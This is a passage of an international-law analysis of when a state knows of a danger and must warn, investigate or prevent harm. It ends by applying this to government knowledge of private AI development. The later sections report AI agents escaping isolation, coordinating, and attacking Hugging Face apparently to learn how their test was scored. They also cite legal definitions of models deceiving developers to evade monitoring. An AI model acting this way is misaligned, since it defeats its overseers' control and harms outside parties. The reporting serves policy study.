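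The Commission's test combines probability and severity. A high probability of significant harm meets it, as does a low probability of disaster, but a very low probability of merely significant harm does not. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The Commission gave no figures, so the test does not settle how unlikely a catastrophe must be before a government may ignore it.

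Risks also change. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. New research might also reveal a weakness in a material that everyone had trusted. A state must therefore regulate the risky activities it knows about, keep looking for others, and keep up with science and technology. It must also require operators to get permission in advance, which obliges it to find out whether risky activities are taking place.

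The International Law Commission reads too much into Corfu Channel when it cites the case for this last duty, to look for harmful acts. The sentence it quotes forbids a state from knowingly allowing such acts but does not require it to look for them. Trail Smelter, the Commission's other authority, supports the duty better, because the tribunal required Canada to make sure that the smelter's conduct met Canada's international obligations.

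The Commission still requires that the harm be foreseeable and that the state knew or should have known the activity carried the risk. Whether there was a risk depends on what an informed observer would have recognised. Whether a particular government should have recognised it is a separate question that depends partly on the state's resources, although the Commission expects even a poor state to monitor hazardous activities.

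A government may need to know very little about a particular accident to be responsible for it, as the Rhine disaster of 1986 shows. Chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the river, and the Commission records that Switzerland accepted responsibility for a lack of due diligence because it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately. That fault did not depend on whether any official had been warned about the site.

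The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only so far as they reflect customary law. The UN General Assembly merely took note of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The Court relied on the commentary to the articles in 2025, which strengthened the case that they reflect custom, but it did so only for the point that richer states must take more care.

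The articles are also limited to harm that follows from the physical quality of an activity. The International Law Commission excluded harm from monetary or social policy for this reason. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the stockpile will explode, but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war. They would cover a laboratory that breeds dangerous viruses, because a virus could escape. Software that criminals might use against foreign hospitals is much harder to include, because the harm depends on what someone later decides to do with it.

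### Whether a state must seek out the science

The 2001 articles require a state to keep up with science. The International Court of Justice went a little further in its climate opinion, holding that due diligence requires states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess how likely and serious the harm is. A government that only reads the information it receives would not meet this requirement.

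The Court accepted that a state's failure to take preventive measures may not be a lack of due diligence if the state cannot obtain the relevant science or properly act on it. For other states, the standard becomes more demanding where generally recognised science shows that significant harm is highly probable, and new discoveries can raise it further.

Uncertainty about a risk does not excuse a state's delay in acting. The Court agreed with an earlier opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". It also held, as the Commission had proposed, that whether a risk exists should be determined objectively.

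A government cannot learn everything it needs to know about a new private project from journals. The Court partly addressed this by requiring states to assess the environmental impact of particularly significant projects in advance, and noted that such assessments can reveal previously unknown information. The International Law Commission similarly would have a state base its decision to authorise a hazardous activity on an assessment of the harm the activity might do abroad. A state that follows this procedure questions the operator before giving permission, when the operator has good reason to answer.

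Climate change was an easy case for a rule about seeking information. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, had already gathered the evidence, and the International Court of Justice called the risk "indisputably established", so no government could plausibly say that the science was hard to find. The duty to seek information matters far more where experts disagree about whether there is a risk, and there the opinion is less helpful. Its reference to plausible indications suggests that a well-argued minority view can be enough to require further study. Requiring the state to stop the activity because of such a view would be a bigger step.

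It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies beyond environmental cases. The Court was asked about the climate system, and it described the duty throughout as a duty to prevent harm to the environment. It drew its precautionary approach largely from environmental declarations and treaties. Advisory opinions are also not binding, and the Court stressed that it was not deciding whether any particular state was responsible.

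On the other hand, the Court took part of its definition of due diligence from the Bosnian Genocide judgment, which did not concern the environment. The Commission's articles define harm as harm to people, property or the environment. It would be odd if a state had to study the danger a chemical plant posed to a neighbour's fish but not to its people.

The duty to seek information therefore extends naturally to physical accidents of all kinds. The case for extending it to harm that passes through computers or depends on other people's choices is weaker, because states have not agreed on a comparable duty to prevent such harm. Israel, for example, has objected to borrowing environmental rules for cyberspace.

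### Enough to investigate, too little to freeze

A government often has more than a general awareness of risk but less than knowledge, such as a tip or a complaint that may be false. The judgment in Ukraine v. Russia is useful here because the Court held that different duties required different amounts of evidence.

Ukraine complained that people in Russia were raising money for armed groups in eastern Ukraine, and that Russia had done nothing to stop them. It relied on the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, a treaty of 1999. The treaty does not cover financing by a state as such, but each state must act against financing by any person, including its own officials. The International Court of Justice read its main duties as follows:

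| Step | What a state must have before it is obliged to act |
|---|---|
| Identify and detect funds | Less evidence than for freezing them |
| Investigate a suspect | Credible information, from any source, that someone who allegedly financed terrorism may be in the country |
| Freeze funds | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the funds are to be used for terrorist financing |
| Seize funds | Possibly a different threshold from freezing, since seizure has more serious consequences |
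| Prosecute | Ordinarily, the results of an investigation |

The difference between the thresholds decided the case. In August 2014 Ukraine sent Russia two diplomatic notes that named individuals and gave details of bank accounts, bank cards and electronic wallets. It sent two less detailed requests for legal assistance in November and December. The Court found that all four documents described the alleged acts of terrorism too vaguely to give Russia reasonable grounds to suspect that the funds were meant for terrorism, so Russia did not have to freeze them. But the August notes contained enough information to require Russia to investigate.

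Russia replied in October 2014 that it needed "factual data", without explaining what was missing. It sent details only on 31 July 2015, almost a year after the first note. By then it had cleared two of the suspects, and it said that several others did not exist in Russia or that it could not locate them. The International Court of Justice noted that Russia generally answered requests for legal assistance within one or two months, and that it should have worked with Ukraine if it had trouble identifying people. The judges found by 13 votes to 2 that Russia had breached its duty to investigate, and rejected Ukraine's other claims under the treaty by 10 to 5, according to the Court's *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024).

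Judge Tuzmukhamedov, whom Russia had appointed for the case, was one of the two dissenters on the duty to investigate. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of his opinion, he thought the majority had set the threshold too low. With a low threshold, a hostile government could keep another country's police busy by sending a stream of accusations. The majority's safeguard was that a state need not investigate unsubstantiated allegations. This is reasonable, although the accused state will usually be the first to decide which allegations are substantiated.

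The threshold for freezing was higher because freezing seriously restricts what people can do with their money, while an investigation normally intrudes less. The evidence required thus rises with the burden a measure imposes. This is compatible with the 2001 articles, under which a greater danger requires more care. A government with weak evidence of a very serious danger can be obliged to make inquiries at once, even if it does not yet have to restrict anyone.

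An early duty to investigate also means that a state gains nothing by ignoring a complaint, since failing to investigate is itself a breach. Under the treaty, the information can come from any source. In discussing freezing, the Court considered whether Russia should have learned the missing details from another source, and found that Ukraine had not shown this.

These thresholds come from a treaty, however, which limits their value as a model. Article 9, on investigation, refers to a person who "is alleged" to have committed an offence, and customary law has no equivalent text. But Article 8 mentions identifying, detecting, freezing and seizing funds in a single sentence, with no separate threshold for each, and the International Court of Justice inferred different thresholds from the nature of the obligations. A court could reason in the same way about other dangers.

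The level of suspicion that triggers a duty also differs from the standard of proof in court. Ukraine needed convincing evidence that Russia had received credible allegations, but not that the allegations were true. A state can therefore be responsible for ignoring a report that was credible at the time but later turned out to be wrong.

### Whose knowledge is the state's

All of these rules refer to what "the state" knows, but states know things only through people. In 1949 the majority reasoned from what look-outs on the coast would have seen to what the Albanian government knew, without explaining the step. Badawi Pasha was clearer. He asked whether Albania, "or, more exactly, the local authorities on the coast", had seen the minelaying, so he evidently accepted that what they saw would count as Albania's knowledge.

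The majority's reasoning can be read in two ways. The look-outs' knowledge may itself have counted as Albania's knowledge, or it may have been evidence that a report had reached someone more senior, as Captain Shtino's orders required. The International Court of Justice did not choose between these readings, but it placed the duty to warn the approaching ships on the "Albanian coastal authorities", who could have signalled without asking a minister. This favours the first reading, at least where the officials who know of a danger can also act on it.

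The choice also affects when a state first knew, and so when its duty to warn began. If the sentries' knowledge counted, Albania knew on the night of the minelaying. If only the government's knowledge counted, Albania did not know until a report reached the government, and never knew if no one sent one.

The general law of state responsibility gives only part of the answer. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of every state organ is the state's own. This rule determines whose failure to warn counts as the state's, but Article 4 does not mention whose knowledge counts.

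Courts face a similar problem when deciding what a state intended. According to *Where is my mind?*, an article on genocidal intent, the International Court of Justice looks for people who committed genocide with the necessary intent and then asks whether their acts are attributable to the state. This works because the same people committed the act and had the intent. Omissions are harder, because one official may know of the danger while another, who does not, fails to give the warning.

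A sensible solution is to count an official's knowledge as the state's if he acquired it in his official work and his job was to act on it or pass it on. This covers the look-outs, who had orders to report every movement in the channel, but not an army cook who saw the ships while on leave. Although the Court never stated such a rule, some harder cases suggest it would work.

Suppose a government inspector finds a chemical tank about to leak into a river that crosses the border, but leaves this out of his report because the owner is a friend. His ministry does not know of the danger. The state should still count as knowing, because it employed him to find such dangers and his silence is the state's conduct under article 4. Otherwise a state would benefit from having inspectors who do not report to their superiors. If the inspector had instead recorded the tank's pressure readings without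 realising what they meant, he would not have known of the danger, and a claimant would have to argue constructive knowledge, meaning that a competent inspector would have understood the readings.

A provincial agency is an easier case, since article 4 expressly covers regional bodies. A national government cannot defend itself by saying that the province never told it. The arbitration over the *Alabama*, a warship built in Britain for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, suggests that it also cannot rely on a constitution that leaves factories to the provinces and gives it no right to their files. The International Law Commission recounts that the tribunal criticised Britain for measuring its duty by the powers its own law gave it, and for overlooking its obligation to amend that law if it was insufficient.

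The judgment in Ukraine v. Russia offers modest support for treating a government as one body. Ukraine's foreign ministry sent some information to Russia's foreign ministry, and Ukrainian investigators sent some to the competent Russian authorities. The International Court of Justice considered both together as information available to Russia when it decided whether Russia had to freeze the funds. It did not ask whether the Russian offices had shared the information with each other.

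An intelligence service is a state organ too, but it often has good reasons to keep what it learns from the rest of the government. A regulator with the power to close a dangerous plant may therefore never see the report that would justify closing it. The claim is against the state, which decided how to divide the information, even though it would be unfair to blame the regulator. If secrecy between departments were a defence, a state could avoid responsibility for a danger its spies had discovered because they had not told the officials who could act.

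The harder issue is usually what the service actually knew. An intercepted conversation may show that someone boasted of a plan, but he may have been lying, so the service has a suspicion rather than knowledge of the plan. Under thresholds like those in the terrorist financing treaty, that suspicion could oblige the state to investigate but not yet to restrict anyone. A rule that counts intelligence as state knowledge may be correct but very difficult to enforce, because an outside claimant will seldom see the intercept.

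Much depends on what the state has hired a contractor to do. Private conduct is not normally attributed to the state, but CCDCOE lists people and entities that exercise governmental authority among those whose conduct is attributed to it. A private firm with legal power to inspect factories and withdraw their licences is in the same position as a public inspector. A consultancy that writes a study for a ministry has no such authority. The ministry learns of the danger when the consultants report it, and if officials ask them to leave out the worst findings, that is deliberate ignorance.

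Engineers at a company that runs a hazardous plant may know everything about the danger, but their knowledge does not become the government's merely because the plant is on the state's territory. Treating it as the government's would bring back the presumption that the Court rejected in 1949. The government has to get the information from the company, and if the company keeps it secret, a claimant must show that the government should have asked for it.

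Sometimes no single official knows enough. A sentry may have seen the ships, a clerk may have known that no foreign vessel had permission to enter, and a diplomat may have heard that an ally was loading mines. Together they had strong evidence that someone was about to mine the channel, but none of them knew it. Saying that Albania actually knew would therefore be artificial. The scattered reports are better evidence that it should have known. What officials knew matters less under the no-harm principle, because a risk can exist even if no official has recognised it, and the government would have to explain why nobody had put the reports together.

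## What knowledge obliges a state to do, and how soon

Albania never disputed the duties it would have had if it had known about the mines, so the International Court of Justice dealt with them in a single paragraph. Albania had to notify shipping in general of the minefield in its waters and warn the approaching British warships of the imminent danger. The parties did not argue about how far such duties extend, so lawyers who apply them to other dangers have to work from the three principles that the Court named as their basis.

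### The grounds for a duty to warn

Britain had relied on the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, a treaty on naval mines. The Court set it aside because it applies in wartime, and based Albania's duties on these principles:

- "elementary considerations of humanity", which it called even more exacting in peace than in war
- the freedom of maritime communication
- every state's obligation not to allow knowingly the use of its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states

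The Court did not say whether any one of them would have been enough.

Considerations of humanity apply because people are in danger, regardless of who created the danger or whether the victims had a right to be there. They therefore support Britain's request that the Court hold Albania responsible even if the warships' passage had not been innocent, since the sailors' lives were at risk either way. The Court found the passage lawful, so it did not need to decide that question.

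The freedom of maritime communication protects traffic, which is why Albania owed notice to all shipping and not only to the ships its look-outs could see. This freedom is the only ground limited to the sea.

A state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights can require more than a warning, since a government that knows mines are being laid and makes no attempt to stop it is allowing the minelaying. But this obligation is a weaker basis for Albania's duty to warn if Albania learned of the mines only after the minelayers had left. One could argue that Albania was still allowing its waters to be used for an unannounced minefield, but considerations of humanity are a simpler basis for the duty.

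The International Court of Justice has itself applied considerations of humanity on land. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), it held that the minimum rules of the Geneva Conventions, which protect people who are not fighting, reflect what it had meant by that phrase in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment. Judge Roberto Ago had serious reservations about how easily his colleagues equated treaties with customary law. The Geneva rules forbid abuses such as murder and execution without a fair trial, but they do not require a government to warn its neighbours. Extending the duty to warn from a minefield at sea to a leaking gas tank near a border is therefore an argument by analogy, though a strong one, because people need a warning as much on land as at sea.

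The obligation concerning territory applies beyond the sea, since the Court attributed it to "every State" and spoke of territory in general. *The State's Duty to Protect in the Absence of Effective Government* treats it as binding whether it is classified as a general principle or as custom. In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) apply it to private actors and to artificial intelligence, such as the use of a social media platform's recommendation algorithm to spread disinformation about another country's election. They are right that the rule does not depend on the technology or on who commits the act. But they also extend it to acts that a state *should* know about, which the Court did not do in 1949.

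### Two hours on 22 October

The International Court of Justice did not know when the mines were laid, so it considered the latest possible date, the night of 21 October. On that assumption, it accepted that notifying the shipping of all states before the explosions would have been difficult and perhaps impossible. But the Court thought it "perfectly possible" to warn the ships near the minefield between about 13:00, when the look-outs reported the British warships, and 14:53 or 14:55, when *Saumarez* struck a mine. It held that the Albanian authorities, who attempted nothing, should immediately have taken all necessary steps to warn the ships.

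This reasoning allowed the Court to hold Albania responsible without fixing the date the mines were laid, because an earlier date would only have given Albania more time to warn ships. But the Court assumed that Albania knew of the minelaying as soon as it happened. If a sentry's report had not reached the coastal command until three the next afternoon, it would have come too late to warn *Saumarez*.

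Krylov thought Albania should not have been held responsible even if it had known about the mines. He argued that the coastguards had neither the time nor the technical means to warn the ships. He gave no details, which makes the objection hard to assess. One of Albania's few launches or motor boats might have reached the ships, which were passing close to an Albanian port. The coastguards could also have tried flags or a lamp, although British crews at action stations might not have trusted a signal from a shore that had fired on their navy in May. A warning shot would have been dangerous because Britain had announced that it would fire back.

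Krylov may have been right that a warning could have failed. But Albania's fault was that it did not try, and he did not explain why two hours were too short for an attempt. His objection is weaker still for *Volage*, which struck a mine more than three hours after the look-outs' report. By then the British knew there was at least one mine in the channel, but someone who knew the minefield's layout could still have told them that there were two rows and where the rows ended.

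Albania's duty depended on when it learned of the mines. It would have had to inform all shipping if it had known a week ahead, but with two hours it had to warn the ships in sight. Its duty also depended on what it could do, since the Court asked whether a warning was possible.

The Court did not discuss how great a burden a warning would have been, but its remark that considerations of humanity are stricter in peace than in war suggests that the burden matters. The 1907 Convention lets a state at war delay its notice of a minefield until "military exigencies permit", but a state at peace has no such reason to wait. A warning might have embarrassed Albania or an ally, but that is a poor reason to let ships sail into a minefield. Driving off the minelayers, however, could have meant a night battle with a stronger force. A government may therefore have to warn at once even when it can reasonably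 hesitate to use force.

### Warning, investigating, stopping and punishing

A state that knows of a danger can respond in several ways, and each calls for different information. To warn ships about a minefield, officials need to know roughly where it is, but not who laid it. To punish the minelayers, they need to know exactly that. The Court's treatment of Albania's failures differed accordingly:

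| Step | What officials need to know | How the Court treated Albania's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the minelaying | That it is about to happen or is under way | Made no finding |
| Notify all shipping | That there are mines, early enough to spread the news | Breach, if Albania knew early enough |
| Warn the approaching ships | That there are mines and that ships are coming | Breach |
| Investigate | That something has exploded | Evidence that Albania had known |
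| Punish the minelayers | Who they are | Made no finding |

The Court treated Albania's failure to notify shipping as a possible breach before the explosions, but only as evidence after the British sweep.

Albania's failure to investigate the explosions is harder to classify. The International Court of Justice described a judicial inquiry as "incumbent" on the state where the explosions happened, which implies a duty. When it judged Britain's minesweeping operation, it also counted Albania's failure to carry out its duties after the explosions in Britain's favour. Yet it did not list the missing inquiry among the omissions that made Albania liable, probably because the two governments had asked who was responsible for the explosions and the deaths, and no later inquiry could have saved anyone. Judge Winiarski, who wanted to treat the failure to investigate as a separate ground of responsibility,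 would have had to explain what damage it caused.

The Court also did not decide whether Albania should have stopped the minelayers. It didn't need to, because the failure to warn was enough to make Albania responsible, and a ruling would have required it to say what a few coastguards could have done against unidentified ships. A state's obligation not to allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights suggests that it must intervene where it can. But the judgment applies only the duty to warn, so those who cite it for a duty to prevent harm are relying on the general principle, not on the breach the Court found.

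Judge Alvarez set these duties out most clearly. In his view, a state must take preventive measures against criminal or harmful acts on its territory, punish the offenders, immediately clarify what happened, and immediately inform the countries concerned of dangers it has learned about. He went further than the majority by considering a state that fails to give this information guilty of complicity. This blurs the Court's careful distinction between responsibility and complicity, since the Court found Albania responsible without finding that it had helped the minelayers. His duty to inform covered only dangers "resulting from the action of other States", so a danger that a private company created would fall only under his duties to prevent, clarify and punish.

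### Tehran: a government with the means to act

The Tehran hostages case concerned a clearer duty to stop harm. Militants took about three hours to overrun the United States embassy on 4 November 1979, while its staff repeatedly called for help. According to the International Court of Justice (1980), no police, soldiers or officials tried to intervene.

The Court found that the Iranian authorities were fully aware of their obligation to protect the embassy, knew from the calls for help that they had to act urgently, had the means to do so, and completely failed to act. It held that this inaction "by itself" was a serious violation, without asking whether the police would have succeeded.

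Iran's conduct on other occasions proved that it had the means to protect the embassy. In February 1979, attackers took the ambassador and his staff prisoner, and Revolutionary Guards promptly arrived with a deputy prime minister and freed them. On 1 November, police protected the embassy from a large crowd. Two days after the embassy fell, militants entered the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah, and the authorities quickly got them out. The Court concluded that the failure to protect the embassy in Tehran was due to more than negligence or a lack of means.

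The same method partly answers Krylov. A court that doubts a government's excuse can look at how that government behaved when it wanted to act. The gunfire of May 1946 shows that Albania's coastal command could react to passing ships, but not that it could send them a message.

After the militants took the building, Iran still had to make every effort to end the occupation at once, restore the embassy and offer reparation. Instead, the foreign minister announced on 5 November that the government supported the militants, and on 17 November Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah. The International Court of Justice held that this approval and the decision to prolong the occupation had made the militants agents of the state, and that Iran was responsible for what they did as well as for its own failure to stop them.

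The militants' conduct became Iran's own because Iran approved of it, and inaction alone would not have been enough. Albania had never publicly approved of the minefield, so its silence could not have made the minelaying Albania's own act.

The Tehran case is a strong precedent for a duty to stop harm, but the duty it enforced was unusually strict. Two treaties, the Vienna Conventions on diplomatic and consular relations, required Iran to take all appropriate steps to protect the embassy and consulates. The Court added that general international law imposed the same obligations, but it was still referring to foreign missions, whose protection is one of the oldest duties of a host state. The case therefore does not establish that a government must send in the police as urgently whenever it hears of a danger to people abroad.

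### Nicaragua: mines without a notice

In 1986 the Court decided another case about mines, in which the respondent's knowledge was not in question because the President of the United States had authorised a government agency to mine Nicaraguan ports. In early 1984, people paid by the agency laid mines in or near El Bluff, Corinto and Puerto Sandino. The United States gave shipping no official public warning before or afterwards. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 27 June 1986* (1986) records that the explosions injured people and damaged property, and that the danger raised marine insurance rates.

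The International Court of Justice treated the failure to warn as a separate wrong from the minelaying. It reasoned that the 1907 Convention requires even states at war to announce their minefields. The Convention did not apply directly, but a state breaches the humanitarian principles behind it by laying mines without warning where foreign ships have a right to sail. The Court quoted the Corfu judgment's words about humanity to support those principles.

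The votes show that the two wrongs were separate, since a judge could leave open whether the minelaying was lawful and still hold that the United States should have told ships about the mines. The judges condemned the minelaying by 12 to 3 and the failure to give notice by 14 to 1. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, and Sir Robert Jennings, the British one, voted against the first finding but for the second. Only Shigeru Oda of Japan voted against both.

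The Nicaragua case confirms that considerations of humanity are enough to create a duty to warn. The mines were in Nicaragua's waters, not American ones, and the Court did not need the rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. It is easy to require a warning from a state that lays mines, because it knows exactly where they are and has chosen to endanger shipping. The case is therefore less useful for dangers that someone else created, and Corfu Channel remains the better precedent for a government that merely discovers one.

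### If no ship had hit a mine

If the four British warships had passed through the minefield unharmed, Albania would have known just as much and still given no warning. Whether it would have broken the law depends on when a state breaches a duty to prevent harm.

Under Article 14(3) of the articles on state responsibility, printed in the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001), a state obliged to prevent a given event breaches that obligation when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues. If Albania's duty was to prevent the explosions, it breached that duty only when *Saumarez* hit the mine, and it would not have breached it if the ships had passed safely.

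The Court applied this rule in the Bosnian Genocide case, holding that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. The duty to act begins earlier, with the serious risk, so a government can be bound to act for weeks before its failure to do so becomes a breach.

There is a good argument that a state can breach a duty to prevent harm before any harm occurs. Coco and Dias classify most duties to protect others as obligations of conduct, under which a court measures what the state did against the required standard. On that view, a government that ignores a danger has already fallen short, even if nobody is hurt. Defenders of article 14(3) can reply that international courts would otherwise have to judge every lapse of care that hurt nobody, and that it is hard to say a state broke a duty to prevent an event that never happened.

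Classifying an obligation as one of conduct or of result does not determine how a court will assess compliance, as the Commission's own example shows. In *Colozza v. Italy*, which concerned a man tried in his absence, the European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result. But it then examined what more Italy could have done, as a court would for an obligation of conduct.

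Article 14(3) covers duties to prevent an event, but a duty to warn, investigate or assess a risk requires a particular act. The state breaches such a duty by not performing that act in time. Russia, for example, breached its duty to investigate Ukraine's complaints about terrorist financing, even though the Court did not find that the suspects had financed terrorism.

Nicaragua relied on treaty rules about prevention when it claimed that Costa Rica's road along their border breached the obligation not to cause transboundary harm (Plakokefalos, 2013). In its 2015 judgment, the Court found that Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, but that Costa Rica had still broken the law by failing to assess the road's environmental impact.

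The duty to warn belongs with these. In 1986 the Court described the breach as laying mines and failing to give notice, without adding that a ship had to strike one. In 1949 it said the obligations were to notify and to warn, and the explosions were the damage that resulted. Neither judgment settles the point, because ships had struck mines in both cases, but on this reading Albania would have been in breach even if all four warships had passed unharmed.

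The difference matters most before anyone is hurt. If silence about a known danger is already a breach, the breach probably continues under article 14(2) for as long as the state fails to warn. Another government that learns of it can then demand a warning without waiting for an explosion. It could not claim compensation for damage that had not happened, but it could get the warning in time to use it.

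## What governments learn about private AI development

Albania could watch its coast by putting soldiers on a hill, but a government cannot observe an AI company's work this way because it happens on private computers. Officials learn about that work mostly from the company, and otherwise from publications, government tests and employees who come forward. Some of these sources would prove that a state knew of a danger, while others would show only that it should have asked about it.

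### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

The clearest example of actual knowledge became public in December 2026. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

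The government had already confirmed that it knew. On 2 December the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other federal cyber security offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". A foreign state would not need to infer the government's knowledge, because officials whose job includes protecting the country's codes had publicly acknowledged receiving the reports.

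The weaknesses are an existing hazard, like the mines, but they are in mathematics used worldwide rather than in American territory. Officials also learned what the companies might soon be able to do. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They were not planning to attack anyone, so this was knowledge of a risk, but the risk came from particular research at known companies. The administration asked them to pause that research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

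The public record does not show when the government first knew, and the companies are withholding their exact discovery dates. VandeHei traces the private conversations back to the summer, but a court would be cautious about one journalist's account of secret talks. The companies' word "promptly" may be more useful, because if a discovery date ever comes out, for example in a lawsuit, a claimant could cite that word to argue that the government knew soon afterwards.

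### Government testing before release

Governments can also learn about AI models by testing them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this under voluntary agreements with developers. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of models not yet released to the public.

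In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the framework to recent break-ins by AI systems that had escaped their developers' control. The NSA helps lead the programme. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

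A test gives a government better knowledge than a company's report does, because the government's own staff see the result. But they learn only what the model can do. A tester who watches a model break into a practice network does not learn how well the company guards the model, when it will release it, or whether anyone will use it against a foreign hospital. The result also applies only to the version tested, and the company may retrain the model the following week or run it with fewer safeguards. A test therefore proves actual knowledge of an ability, but a claimant would have to infer from other facts that officials knew of a specific danger.

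Finding such things out is the testers' job, so their knowledge readily counts as the state's. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff of the American centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This makes it more plausible that an alarming result would reach senior officials who could act on it. It may also make the result harder to trace, since an informal report need not leave a document.

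Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, also tests models by agreement with developers. Most of the leading developers are American, so the institute often learns about dangers on another state's territory. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, see it as a source of trusted expertise for American policymakers. If the institute warned Washington about an American model, Britain would have a dated copy of the warning, whereas in 1946 it had no direct evidence that Albania knew about the mines.

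### What companies must report by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to require reports about serious incidents at AI developers. It covers "frontier developers", those that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as the police, within 24 hours.

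New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. Until then, California's law is the only one of the three under which officials can receive incident reports.

All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, and narrowly. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An official who reads such a report learns of a disaster that has already begun. The fourth category does not require harm, but all of its conditions must be met:

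- The model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The way it happened demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

A report in this category would be the best evidence of actual knowledge that these laws could produce, because it would describe a specific model that had recently evaded control. But the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. An official who receives two vague sentences knows that something went wrong but may not know what. If the official doesn't ask for details, a claimant would have to rely on constructive knowledge and argue that a competent official would have asked.

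California also requires large developers to report on models they use only internally. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a developer must send the office a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. A summary that describes a serious risk gives officials actual knowledge of the company's opinion. Arnold and Llerena argue that if the law requires a summary of whatever assessments a company makes but does not prescribe how thorough they must be, the company has a reason to make fewer or weaker ones.

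These reports go to Sacramento and not to Washington, but that does not matter much to a foreign state, since what a regional body knows counts as the country's knowledge. SB 53 allows the office to forward incident reports to the federal government but does not require it to. Some U.S. state laws even restrict sharing what companies disclose about internal use. Arnold and Llerena find this hard to understand, since federal officials are the ones who deal with threats to national security.

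The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Developers of such models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission belongs to an international organisation, so a report that reaches only the Commission does not by itself give France or Ireland actual knowledge. The United States could still learn of the report, because Article 78(5) allows the Commission and the member states to share confidential information with countries outside the Union that have agreed to protect it. A European warning about a company in San Francisco would be strong evidence of what the US government knew from that date.

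### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an incident at OpenAI showed how little governments might learn through these channels. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, using tens of thousands of agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models for others to download. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack began on 11 July.

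Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to KQED, the company described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and that one of the models involved was unreleased. It is less clear what officials had heard by then. The National (2026) reported that Hugging Face had notified law enforcement of the breach, without specifying which agencies. When the newspaper asked whether OpenAI had told the federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment, and neither the White House's cyber security office nor OpenAI had replied by publication on 23 July.

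Nothing in this record shows that any American official knew of the attack while it was going on. Some law enforcement officers knew of a break-in once Hugging Face reported it, but they may not have been able to tell who was behind it. By 21 July, it was public information that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

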